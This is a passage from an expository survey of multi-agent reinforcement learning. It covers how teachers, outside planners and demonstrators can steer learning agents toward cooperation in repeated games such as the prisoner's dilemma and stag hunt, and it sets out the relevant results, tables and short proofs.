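A learner with the higher starting values makes the same correction, because δΦ(s′) and Φ(s) are already part of its estimates for the two states. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so doesn't affect which action looks better. The two learners behave identically under any exploration rule that depends only on differences between values, including acting at random with probability ε and the temperature rule that Brafman and Tennenholtz used.

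Potential-based shaping thus changes how quickly a single agent in a fixed environment learns, but not what it eventually learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended both results to several learners. Shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change which one the learners reach, because each learner's early choices affect what the others experience.

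Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small coordination game. One agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the payoff is 10 if both agents then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the payoff of 10 in 72 percent of runs. Potentials that encouraged matching raised this to 100 percent. Potentials that encouraged mismatching lowered it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium. The agents learned to mismatch only when they were rewarded for it with a bonus that was not potential-based.

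### Pavlov as a starting point

The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has several equilibria, so a teacher's starting values might steer play towards a cooperative one. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2008) tried this with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. They looked for a strategy that is *subgame perfect* against itself, meaning that it is a best response after every history, including those that arise only by mistake. Learners that keep exploring make such mistakes regularly.

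Tit-for-tat fails this test. A teacher following tit-for-tat defects after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat, the two then take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 21 to the teacher. Cooperating instead would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 30.

Only three of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies pass: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which Babes and colleagues call *Pavlov*. Meylahn and Janssen later found the same three. Pavlov has by far the highest payoff because two Pavlov players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

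The value of each state to a Pavlov player facing another follows directly from the payoffs.

| Last round | Both players now | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 |
| Teacher cooperated, learner defected | defect | 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 |
| Teacher defected, learner cooperated | defect | 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 |
| Both defected | cooperate | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 |

Neither player gains by deviating from Pavlov. Defecting when Pavlov would cooperate earns 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, less than 30. Cooperating when Pavlov would defect earns 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2, less than 28. But in the standard game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 in that round instead of 4. The total is then 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, more than 30, so Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues state that a cooperative subgame perfect equilibrium would then require players to remember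 two rounds.

Their teacher, Q+shaping, is a Q-learner that uses these four state values as potentials. In effect, it starts with the values 30, 28, 28 and 30 instead of zeros. Both actions in a state start with the same value, so the shaping can favour cooperation only through the value of the next state. With these starting values, the teacher's early updates move its estimates towards the following numbers.

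| Teacher's estimate moves towards | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher cooperates | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2 |
| Teacher defects | 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2 | 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 |

The prisoner's dilemma now has the structure of a stag hunt for the teacher. Cooperating is better in any state where the learner cooperates more than 7/9 of the time. A teacher that starts with zeros initially compares only the immediate payoffs, which favor defection by 1 however often the learner cooperates.

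### How well the shaped teacher taught

Babes and colleagues wanted an agent that could earn nearly 3 a round by teaching a Q-learner to cooperate, and nearly 4 by learning to exploit a player that always cooperates. They ran 1,000 games of 40,000 rounds for each pairing and scored the last 5,000 rounds. The table gives the agent's average payoff. The quartiles are the scores that a quarter, half and three quarters of the runs fell below.

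| Agent | Against a Q-learner (quartiles) | Against always-cooperate (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.100, 0.105, 0.110 | 3.000 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926, 2.930, 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.507, 2.781, 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q+shaping | 2.253, 2.786, 2.811 | 3.965 |

Shaping barely changed the median and lowered the upper quartile, but it helped the runs that went badly, raising the lower quartile from 1.507 to 2.253. A quarter of the runs still ended below 2.253, so Babes and colleagues are generous in calling this consistent teaching. Tit-for-tat was a better and far more reliable teacher, but it couldn't exploit a player that always cooperates. Among the four agents, Q+shaping came closest to both teaching well and exploiting such a player.

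The scores also suggest that Q+shaping usually led to the intended equilibrium. A Q-learner that has learned to exploit a constant cooperator should defect except when it explores, so a score of 3.965 means exploration changed its move in about 3.5 percent of rounds. Two Pavlov players that make mistakes at this rate would each earn about 2.80, close to the median and upper quartile for Q+shaping.

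Untaught Q-learners also cooperated in many runs, unlike the pairs that defected throughout in *Kant-Q*. One likely reason is that lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4 makes Pavlov an equilibrium, so learners can learn it without help. The experiment therefore tests shaping in an unusually favourable game. Babes and colleagues mention further experiments suggesting that shaping can select a particular equilibrium in games such as chicken, but they give no figures.

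The teacher also has to learn more slowly than its partner. Its learning rate was 0.01 and the learner's was 0.02. The starting values fade as the teacher learns, so the learner must adapt while those values still influence the teacher's play. If the learner is too slow, the teacher adapts to the learner's early defection and becomes a follower. Babes and colleagues consider this difficulty unavoidable in an agent that teaches and follows at once. Crandall and Goodrich had the same difficulty with SPaM.

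Unequal learning rates help in larger groups too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* simulated cooperative populations and disrupted the strategies of random fractions of their members. Populations whose members all learned at the same rate never returned to cooperation, while those with varied rates always did. The slow learners kept cooperating with cooperators long enough for the others to start cooperating again.

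### A reward for returning favours and harm

The shaping in Q+shaping loses its influence as the teacher learns. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives a teacher called *Reciprocator* a more lasting incentive to reciprocate. *Reciprocator* rewards itself for treating the learner as the learner has treated it.

It first estimates how much each player's action has helped or harmed the other. The *value influence* of the learner's action on the teacher is

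VI(L→T) = Q(actual actions) − average Q(learner acts as usual)

Here Q is the teacher's expected total payoff, and the average is over the actions the learner might have taken, weighted by how often it takes them. The teacher's own action stays fixed in the comparison. VI(T→L) measures the teacher's influence on the learner in the same way. Reciprocator then updates a running balance B and calculates its extra reward R:

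B(t) = B(t − 1) + VI(L→T) − VI(T→L)

R(t) = B(t − 1) · VI(T→L)

A positive balance means the learner has helped the teacher more than the teacher has helped the learner. The teacher then earns extra reward for helping the learner, or for harming the learner if the balance is negative. Because the balance subtracts the teacher's own influence, these responses move it back toward zero, much as SPaM's guilt account ends a punishment once the learner has lost its gain.

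For example, suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, and that both players have been cooperating half the time. Counting only immediate payoffs, cooperating has an influence of 1 and defecting has an influence of −1. If the teacher cooperates and the learner defects, the balance goes from 0 to −1 − 1 = −2. In the next round, the teacher's extra reward is (−2) × (−1) = 2 for defecting and (−2) × 1 = −2 for cooperating. If the learner had cooperated and the teacher had defected, the balance would be 2, and the teacher would get extra reward for cooperating. Zhou and colleagues multiplied this reward by 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, which in this example would easily outweigh the payoff lost by cooperating.

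Reciprocator has to see both players' actions and payoffs, but it doesn't need to know how the learner learns. It estimates what is usual from stored games rather than just the latest one. Otherwise a learner could behave badly for a short time and make that the new standard.

### Reciprocator's results

Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocator with other agents that try to influence a learner. LOLA anticipates the learner's next update, M-MAML learns good starting strategies, and M-FOS trains over many complete learning runs. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The table shows the reward per round for a naive learner and its partner.

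| Partner | Naive learner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| M-MAML | −1.28 | −1.25 |
| M-FOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |

The naive learner did best when paired with Reciprocator, and the two earned nearly the same. M-FOS earned more by exploiting the learner. Reciprocator was hard to exploit, earning −1.06 against M-FOS, which earned −0.98.

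These players improved their strategies using exact formulas for their expected payoffs. When they had to learn from sampled games of 32 rounds, Reciprocator still taught the naive learner to cooperate, but its own cooperation rate rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer differs from what is usual, so the learner's influence falls to zero. The teacher's extra reward for reciprocating then fades, and it begins to defect for its own gain. The learner responds by defecting more often, which restores its influence and the teacher's extra reward.

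Because Reciprocator's extra reward is not potential-based, it can also change the teacher's best strategy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-picked weight on that reward may poorly balance influencing the learner against earning immediate payoffs.

They also tested Reciprocator in Coins, where two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. When a naive learner played with Reciprocator, a growing share of the coins it collected were its own colour, and both players ended with positive payoffs. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's strategy. The result for two Reciprocators is weaker evidence about teaching, since both had an added reward for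 reciprocating.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. In the prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocator shaped its partner in none of the eight runs with the published formula but in all eight with the released code, so the equations above may not fully describe the agent that produced the original results. The paper's check in Coins was uninformative because two naive learners without a Reciprocator also passed it in one of two control runs.

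Lee and colleagues entered the version based on the released code in a tournament, where it came seventh of nine in the prisoner's dilemma. This version had access to its opponent's strategy and payoffs, and before every update it played 2,048 practice matches of 20 rounds that did not count towards its score. Such practice would be difficult or impossible with a partner that can refuse to play.

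### Reciprocity without an added reward

More recent methods try to produce reciprocity without an artificial reward. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), an agent uses public observations to model how others respond to reputations. It then calculates how its actions and its public judgements of others will eventually affect its own payoffs.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, change how the teacher evaluates its actions. Their teacher never sees the learner's payoffs. It predicts how the learner will respond to each action, then uses its own value estimates to judge the outcome as if the two had swapped places:

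Q_C = Q(own action, learner's action) + w · Q(learner's predicted action, own action)

The weight w sets how much the learner's payoff counts in the teacher's reward. With w = 1 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a teacher that expects the learner to cooperate scores 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting. If it expects the learner to defect, it scores 0 + 4 = 4 for cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting. The teacher therefore cooperates in both cases, which makes it easy to exploit. When paired with a learner that used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, the teacher earned 0.7 and the learner earned 3.7.

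Morri and colleagues therefore also train a hostile strategy, by subtracting the last term instead of adding it. The teacher normally cooperates while keeping a running total of how far the learner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total passes a threshold, the teacher plays the hostile strategy for a fixed number of rounds, resets the total and returns to cooperating.

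With this switch, the joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. This means both players cooperated in more than 99 percent of rounds at the end of training. The result was the same whether the teacher trained beforehand or learned alongside its partner. In the traveller's dilemma, where players do best together by naming high numbers but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, training the teacher beforehand raised the joint payoff from 16.8 to 19.3 out of 20. Two PPO learners reached 14.

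Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Players can also zap each other, which stops the target from acting for five rounds. The switching teacher zapped far more often than the purely cooperative one, and the PPO learner cleaned more on average. But the average joint payoff was 16, compared with 18 with the purely cooperative teacher and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small relative to the variation over five runs. A zapped player can't clean, so punishing the learner also leaves fewer apples for the teacher.

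## An outside planner that pays or fines the learners

The teachers described so far all take part in the game and can influence the learner only through their own moves. An outside *planner* watches the learners play each other, without playing itself, and adds payments or fines to what they earn, which changes the game. Unlike shaping rewards, these payments cost somebody money. A planner with unlimited money can buy any behaviour, so researchers have concentrated on how little a planner can spend and whether it can ever stop intervening.

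### A planner that learns what to pay

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that learns to raise the players' total payoff V, not counting the planner's own payments. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because a payment affects V only by changing what the players learn.

The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. Each player i adjusts its policy parameters θᵢ by a small step in the direction that raises its own income:

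Δθᵢ = ηᵢ · ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here Vᵢ is the player's expected payoff from the game, Vᵢᵖ is its expected payment from the planner, ηᵢ is the step size, and ∇ᵢ is the rate of change with respect to θᵢ. After these steps, the total payoff will be roughly V plus the sum of Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV over all players. The planner changes its own parameters θₚ in the direction that raises this sum:

Δθₚ = ηₚ · Σ ηᵢ · (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) · ∇ᵢV

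The factor ∇ᵢV measures how much the group would gain if player i changed its behaviour slightly. The factor in brackets measures how far a change in the payments would push player i that way. The idea comes from LOLA, where a player uses it to benefit itself instead of the group.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, whatever the other player does. The planner's updates therefore keep widening the gap between its rewards for cooperating and for defecting. Once the gap exceeds 1, the players' own learning moves them towards cooperation.

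Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of learners without memory, each with a single parameter that sets its probability of cooperating. The learners began by cooperating 25 percent of the time and played 4,000 rounds. The planner could raise or lower each player's payoff by up to 3 and incurred a small penalty for large interventions. In all three games, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each player 1. The joint cooperation rates below are averages over ten runs.

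| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff for cooperating with a defector | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Joint cooperation with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Joint cooperation 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Average incentives per round | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

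In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation, which takes few payments while cooperation is rare. Once the players mostly cooperated, punishing defection took fewer interventions than rewarding cooperation, so the planner stopped paying for mutual cooperation and relied on fines. The amount it handed out then fell towards zero. A planner also got ten players to cooperate in a larger prisoner's dilemma, where they otherwise learned to defect.

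These results depend on the planner having exact formulas for the players' expected payoffs and knowing their internal parameters. When it had to estimate the payoffs from sampled play, joint cooperation fell to 61 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52 percent in chicken, while the incentives rose to 3.31 and 2.65 a round. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring the players' parameters from their actions but left testing this to future work.

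Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move money between the players. Joint cooperation stayed at 99 percent in chicken but fell to 91 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 69 percent in the stag hunt. The spread of the stag hunt results fits seven successful runs and three complete failures. They explain that the best intervention in a stag hunt is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution can't do.

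Redistribution could still have worked in principle. In all three games, cooperation becomes the better choice if the planner transfers a payoff of slightly more than 1 from a player who defects to one who cooperates. But the planner can do this only when the players act differently, which seldom happens once both mostly defect, so it has few chances to influence them.

Players can also reward each other. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second policy that decides how much reward to give the others. The agent, called LIO, trains this policy by working out how a reward will change the recipient's next learning step and how that change will affect its own payoff. LIO agents outperformed both ordinary learners and opponent-shaping agents, often by finding a nearly optimal division of labour. In Cleanup, a larger version of the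 river-cleaning game described earlier, one agent learned to clean while the other collected apples and rewarded it for cleaning.

### Regret and the steering problem

Baumann's planner has to know how the players learn. Other researchers assume only that the players have little *regret*. A player's regret after T rounds is the total it would have earned from its best fixed action, minus what it actually earned:

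regret = max over a of Σ v(a, others' moves) − Σ v(actual moves)

Suppose a learner cooperates for 100 rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, and its partner cooperates in 60 of them. The learner earns 180. Defecting throughout would have earned 60 × 5 + 40 × 1 = 340, so its regret is the difference, 160. This calculation keeps the partner's moves fixed, even though the partner might have responded to the defections. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, typically in proportion to √T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

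*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2023 paper) defines the *steering problem* for such players. The planner knows the game, a target equilibrium, and a bound R(T) on each player's regret, including the effect of the planner's payments. It can pay players but can't fine them. As the number of rounds T grows, the average payment to each player and the distance between the actual outcomes and the target must both shrink to zero. When the target is a single combination of actions, this distance is twice the share of rounds in which the players choose a different combination.

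For games in which everyone moves once per round, they scale all payoffs to between 0 and 1 and use a simple payment rule with a small bonus α.

| Payment to a player | All others play the target | Someone else does not |
|---|---|---|
| The player plays its target action | α | 1 + α |
| The player does something else | 0 | 0 |

If the others play the target, a player's target action is already a best response, because the target is an equilibrium. If they don't, the extra payment of 1 covers anything the player could lose by playing the target action. Either way, the target action earns at least α more than any alternative.

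Let n be the number of players, ε = 4nR(T)/T and α = √ε. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average payment to each player and the distance from the target are then both at most 2√ε, once T is large enough that α is no more than 1. (They measure R(T) relative to the most a player can earn in a round, payments included, and the factor of 4 allows for this.)

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Each time a player misses its target action, it adds at least α to its regret. The players' shares of missed rounds therefore add up to at most ε/α.
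2. The distance from the target is at most twice that sum, or 2ε/α.
3. A player receives at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds where someone else misses. Its average payment is therefore at most α + ε/α.
4. Setting α = √ε makes both limits equal to 2√ε.

A larger bonus would bring the players to the target faster but cost more once they were there. With two players and R(T) = √T, the limit after a million rounds is about 18 percent of the payoff range. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The limit on total spending grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), even though the average payment shrinks.

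No fixed total budget is enough for every group of no-regret learners. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two players who can coordinate on either of two equilibria and are in the worse one. The players stay there whenever neither would gain by leaving. Each time the planner wants to get them to leave, it has to offer payments, and the players can then choose moves that earn them more than 1/2 in total from the planner. A planner with a budget of B can afford this at most 2B times. After that, the players return to the worse equilibrium permanently, and their regret is still low enough to count as no-regret learners.

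Steering is harder in games with several moves per round if the planner sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues showed that, in this setting, no fixed cap on the payment per round works in every game, because the planner may have to set a very large payment for a situation that rarely arises. But in most of the games they simulated, a cap of at most eight times the payoff range was enough.

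### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma compared

These guarantees hold only if the target is already an equilibrium, as mutual cooperation is in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. There, the planner can promise slightly more than 2 to any player who cooperates while the other defects. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, and once both cooperate, the planner pays nothing.

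In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a planner that can only pay the players cannot get them to cooperate for free. When both cooperate, each earns 3 but could earn 5 by defecting, so the planner must pay each player at least 2 in every round for as long as it wants them to cooperate. The total of 4 a round equals everything the players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Monderer and Tennenholtz observed the general rule in 2004: a planner that makes only nonnegative payments can establish an outcome for free only if that outcome is already an equilibrium without the payments.

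A fine can replace the lasting payment. If defecting brings a fine of slightly more than 2, cooperation is always the better choice, and nobody pays the fine while both players cooperate. But the planner must be able to collect the fine and must stay in place, and players that explore will sometimes defect and be fined. Alternatively, when only one player defects, the planner could transfer slightly more than 2 from that player to the cooperator, which costs the planner nothing.

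In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner came to rely on fines, so its spending fell almost to zero even though the players still needed the threat of a fine to cooperate. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, each player could again gain 1 by defecting. Neither player had any memory, so they couldn't punish defection themselves.

In the stag hunt tested, cooperating gives a higher payoff whenever the other player cooperates more than half the time. Cooperation was at 99 percent when the planner stopped intervening, so the players' own learning kept it there. In the version of chicken tested, defecting gives a higher payoff once the other player cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so at least one player had a reason to start defecting again. Joint cooperation averaged 53.8 percent but varied widely between runs, and some pairs were probably still changing when the experiment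 ended.

The stag hunt result is consistent with the proof that no fixed budget is enough for every possible no-regret learner. Those learners include players that return to the worse equilibrium when the money runs out, which the simple gradient learners in Baumann's experiment had no tendency to do.

### Influencing no-regret learners by play alone

A teacher that plays in the game and cannot pay is much more limited. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that such a teacher can get arbitrarily close to its *Stackelberg value* against any no-regret learner. This value is the most the teacher could earn by committing to a fixed strategy, which may be a random mix of actions, if the learner then best responds. The teacher plays the best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is the learner's only best response. Any other response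 then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose it often. Bully uses the same approach but considers only single actions.

The theorem assumes that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mixture of its others. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma violates this assumption, but the definition of regret is enough to analyze that game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting would have earned the learner at least 1 more in each round where it cooperated. If it cooperates in a share c of rounds, its average regret is at least c, so for a no-regret learner c must shrink to zero. No sequence of moves or threats can teach such a learner to keep cooperating. The planner's payments work because they change what each action would have earned. Brafman and Tennenholtz succeeded without payments because their memoryless Q-learner, which updated only the value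 of the action it had just tried, was not a no-regret learner.

In both the stag hunt and chicken, the best commitment is to the single action that Bully plays. It leads a no-regret learner to cooperate, as it did with Littman and Stone's Q-learners.

Deng and colleagues also showed that a teacher can't do better than the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, as in all these games, or if it has no *swap regret*. A learner has no swap regret if it would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

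A teacher can sometimes earn more from a *mean-based* learner, one that nearly always plays the action with the best total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the teacher chooses the row, and the teacher's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

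The teacher wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the teacher plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and no fixed mixture earns the teacher more than 0.

The teacher can earn about 1 a round by changing strategy halfway through. It plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The teacher then switches to Bottom. Left's total soon becomes negative, and Middle's total still includes its losses from the first half, so the learner plays Right almost until the end. The block-pushing teacher of 1996 similarly exploited outdated estimates, although its aim was to get both agents to work.

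### When the planner does not know the payoffs

Steering a learner by play usually requires knowing its payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proved that a teacher who lacks this knowledge can't reach the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. Even if only two sets of learner payoffs are possible, some no-regret algorithm prevents the teacher from succeeding in both cases.

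The teacher can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates its strategy. For example, suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The direction of each shift shows which action the learner prefers against the teacher's latest strategy. The teacher can use a binary search to find the point at which this preference changes, then commit to a strategy slightly to the side where the learner prefers the action the teacher wants. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar found another method for learners whose update formula and step sizes the teacher knows.

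A planner that can pay doesn't need to know the update rule. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to discover the payoffs of any no-regret learner. The planner starts by paying the same amount for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for actions the learner has just used and raises the others. The learner then moves towards whichever action now earns the most. The average payments come to cancel the differences between the learner's own payoffs. For instance, if defecting is worth 0.2 more than cooperating, the average payment for cooperating ends up 0.2 higher than for defecting.

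With several players, the planner measures one player at a time. It uses signals to tell the others which actions to take and pays them well for complying. The method assumes that each player has low regret for every signal separately. Without signals, a player that did well enough in earlier rounds could ignore the new payments for a long time and still have low regret overall.

Once the planner knows the payoffs, it can decide whether lasting payments are worth their cost. Zhang, Chen and colleagues define a *correlated equilibrium with payments* as a plan of recommendations and payments in which no player gains by disobeying a recommendation. They prove that the planner's average result approaches that of the best such plan. Even a planner that knows the game from the start can do no better in the long run against some no-regret learners.

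In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the best plan depends on how the planner counts its costs. If it values the players' total payoff minus its own payments, mutual cooperation is worth 2, because the players earn 6 and the planner pays them 4. Mutual defection without payments is also worth 2. If one player cooperates while the other defects, the total is 5, and the cooperator needs a payment of 1 to keep cooperating, which leaves 4. This planner would therefore have the players take turns exploiting each other. A planner would choose mutual cooperation only if it placed extra value on cooperation or didn't count payments as a full cost.

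*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method for games with several moves per round. The planner sees only the outcome of each round. It mixes rounds that test the players' preferences with rounds in which it recommends actions and pays players for following them. Over T rounds, the average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

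They tested it 20 times on a stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The players soon learned to follow the planner's recommendations, which were close to random at first. The planner took longer to learn to always recommend the stag. It aims for the best equilibrium of the original game, so the same method would lead players to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the planner does not know the learning rule

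A planner with limited time also has to know how quickly the learners respond. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study learners whose next strategy depends only on their current one and the latest rewards. The planner knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules, but it gets only one attempt with the real learners, so it first practises on simulations of every rule on the list.

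Huang and colleagues compared planners in a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, where the learners' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. Some planners were trained for one of the two rates, and another updated its estimate of the rate during the run. Each planner had 500 steps. The table gives the share of runs that came within 0.01 of the goal, followed by the total paid.

| Planner | Slow learners | Fast learners |
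|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

A planner usually fails if it wrongly assumes the learners are fast, and overpays by nearly half if it wrongly assumes they are slow. A planner that updates its beliefs about their speed avoids most of both problems. In a grid-world stag hunt, Huang and colleagues also steered learners controlled by neural networks towards the stag, using only observations of their recent behaviour.

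Payments can also give learners a reason to respond slowly. Huang and colleagues simulated ten agents, some of which reduced their learning rates when payments were high, prolonging the period in which they might be paid. These agents behave like the others until payments pass a threshold, so weak incentives don't reveal them. A planner trained to choose informative payments identified the agents' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while doing so with random payments took more than 300. The trained planner then nearly matched the results of one that knew the types from the start.

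## Demonstrating cooperative play to a learner

A teacher can also show the learner what to do, without changing the payoffs or the learner's partner. In *learning by demonstration*, the teacher chooses the learner's moves for a few rounds, and the learner records what the teacher did in each situation. The learner then uses these records when it plays by itself. The teacher is typically someone on the learner's side, such as its owner, and neither of them controls the partner. Au (2008) took a related approach in a dissertation on repeated games, combining recordings of different pairs of players into a single strategy.

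Researchers have mostly used demonstration in robotics, where the teacher usually knows how to do the task. In a repeated game, good play depends on the partner, so a teacher who doesn't know the partner has to learn during the game too. Early demonstrations may therefore be bad, and later ones may contradict them. An expert can't entirely avoid this problem either. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

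### The gate game

*Learning By Demonstration in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Crandall, Altakrori and Hassan, 2011) tested the idea in a prisoner's dilemma played on a grid. Two players start each round in opposite corners, and each tries to reach the other's corner in as few steps as possible. A barrier with four gates lies between them, and gate 1 is on the shortest route.

- If only one player enters gate 1, gates 1 to 3 close and the other player has to take the long way through gate 4.
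- If both try gate 1 at once, gates 1 and 2 close and both have to use gate 3.
- If both choose gate 2, both get through.

Trying gate 1 counts as defecting, and choosing any other gate counts as cooperating. The table shows how many steps each player needs if both take the shortest available path, with the row player first. Fewer steps are better.

| Gate game (steps) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
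| Cooperate | 16, 16 | 32, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 32 | 25, 25 |

These payoffs make cooperation easier to teach. Steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when the discount factor is at least 0.4, compared with at least 2/3 in the standard game.

But the table describes only players that already know the routes to their goals. A beginner moves at random and seldom reaches its goal within the round's 40 moves, so its choice of gate hardly affects its score. As it learns the routes, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting change, so it has to learn navigation and cooperation together.

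Two ordinary reinforcement learners did worse than if both had defected. They typically took turns, with one going through gate 1 while the other wandered until time ran out. When Crandall and colleagues ruled out moves that were unlikely to bring a player closer to an open gate or its goal, the learners found the routes much faster but settled on mutual defection. SPaM taught an ordinary learner to cooperate, but it needed the same help with navigation and had to know its partner's payoffs. Demonstrations might replace this built-in knowledge, since a teacher who walks to gate 2 shows both the route and the choice of gate.

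### Copying the teacher or learning from results

The simpler of the two algorithms, *Imitator*, only copies. It finds the k recorded demonstrations that most resemble the current situation and gives each a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + distance²)

The probability of choosing an action is that action's share of the total weight. Suppose the three nearest demonstrations are at distances 0, 1 and 2, so their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If the demonstrations at distances 0 and 2 show a step up and the one at distance 1 shows a step right, Imitator steps up with probability 1.2/1.7, or 71 percent.

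The distance depends on both players' positions, the state of the gates, nearby walls, and the gate each player used in the previous round. Including the previous round's gates lets Imitator copy a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat.

*MCRL-LbD* (Monte Carlo reinforcement learning with learning by demonstration) copies at first but also tracks its own results. Its value V(s, a) is based on the average number of steps it has needed after taking action a in state s, counting the rest of the current round and all of the next. Looking one round ahead is enough to learn from tit-for-tat, because cooperating now saves the learner 8 to 10 steps over the two rounds, whatever tit-for-tat is about to do and whatever the learner does next.

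In each state, MCRL-LbD copies the demonstrations with probability p(s) and otherwise takes the action with the best value:

p(s) = 0.02 + (1 − support)³

For each action, the algorithm averages the weights of the k most similar demonstrations. The support is the highest of these averages. When the learner has seen nothing similar, the support is close to 0 and the learner always copies. It copies 14.5 percent of the time at a support of 0.5, and 2 percent at the maximum of 1. The learner relies more on its own values as it sees more demonstrations, but the rule does not check whether those values are accurate.

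### Three demonstrators

No people took part in the experiment. Crandall and colleagues hand-coded three demonstrators to stand in for human teachers:

- A well-informed teacher played tit-for-tat.
- A poorly informed teacher chose between gates 1 and 2 at random.
- An improving teacher began by defecting, shifted gradually to random choices over the next 25 rounds of demonstrations, and then to tit-for-tat over another 65.

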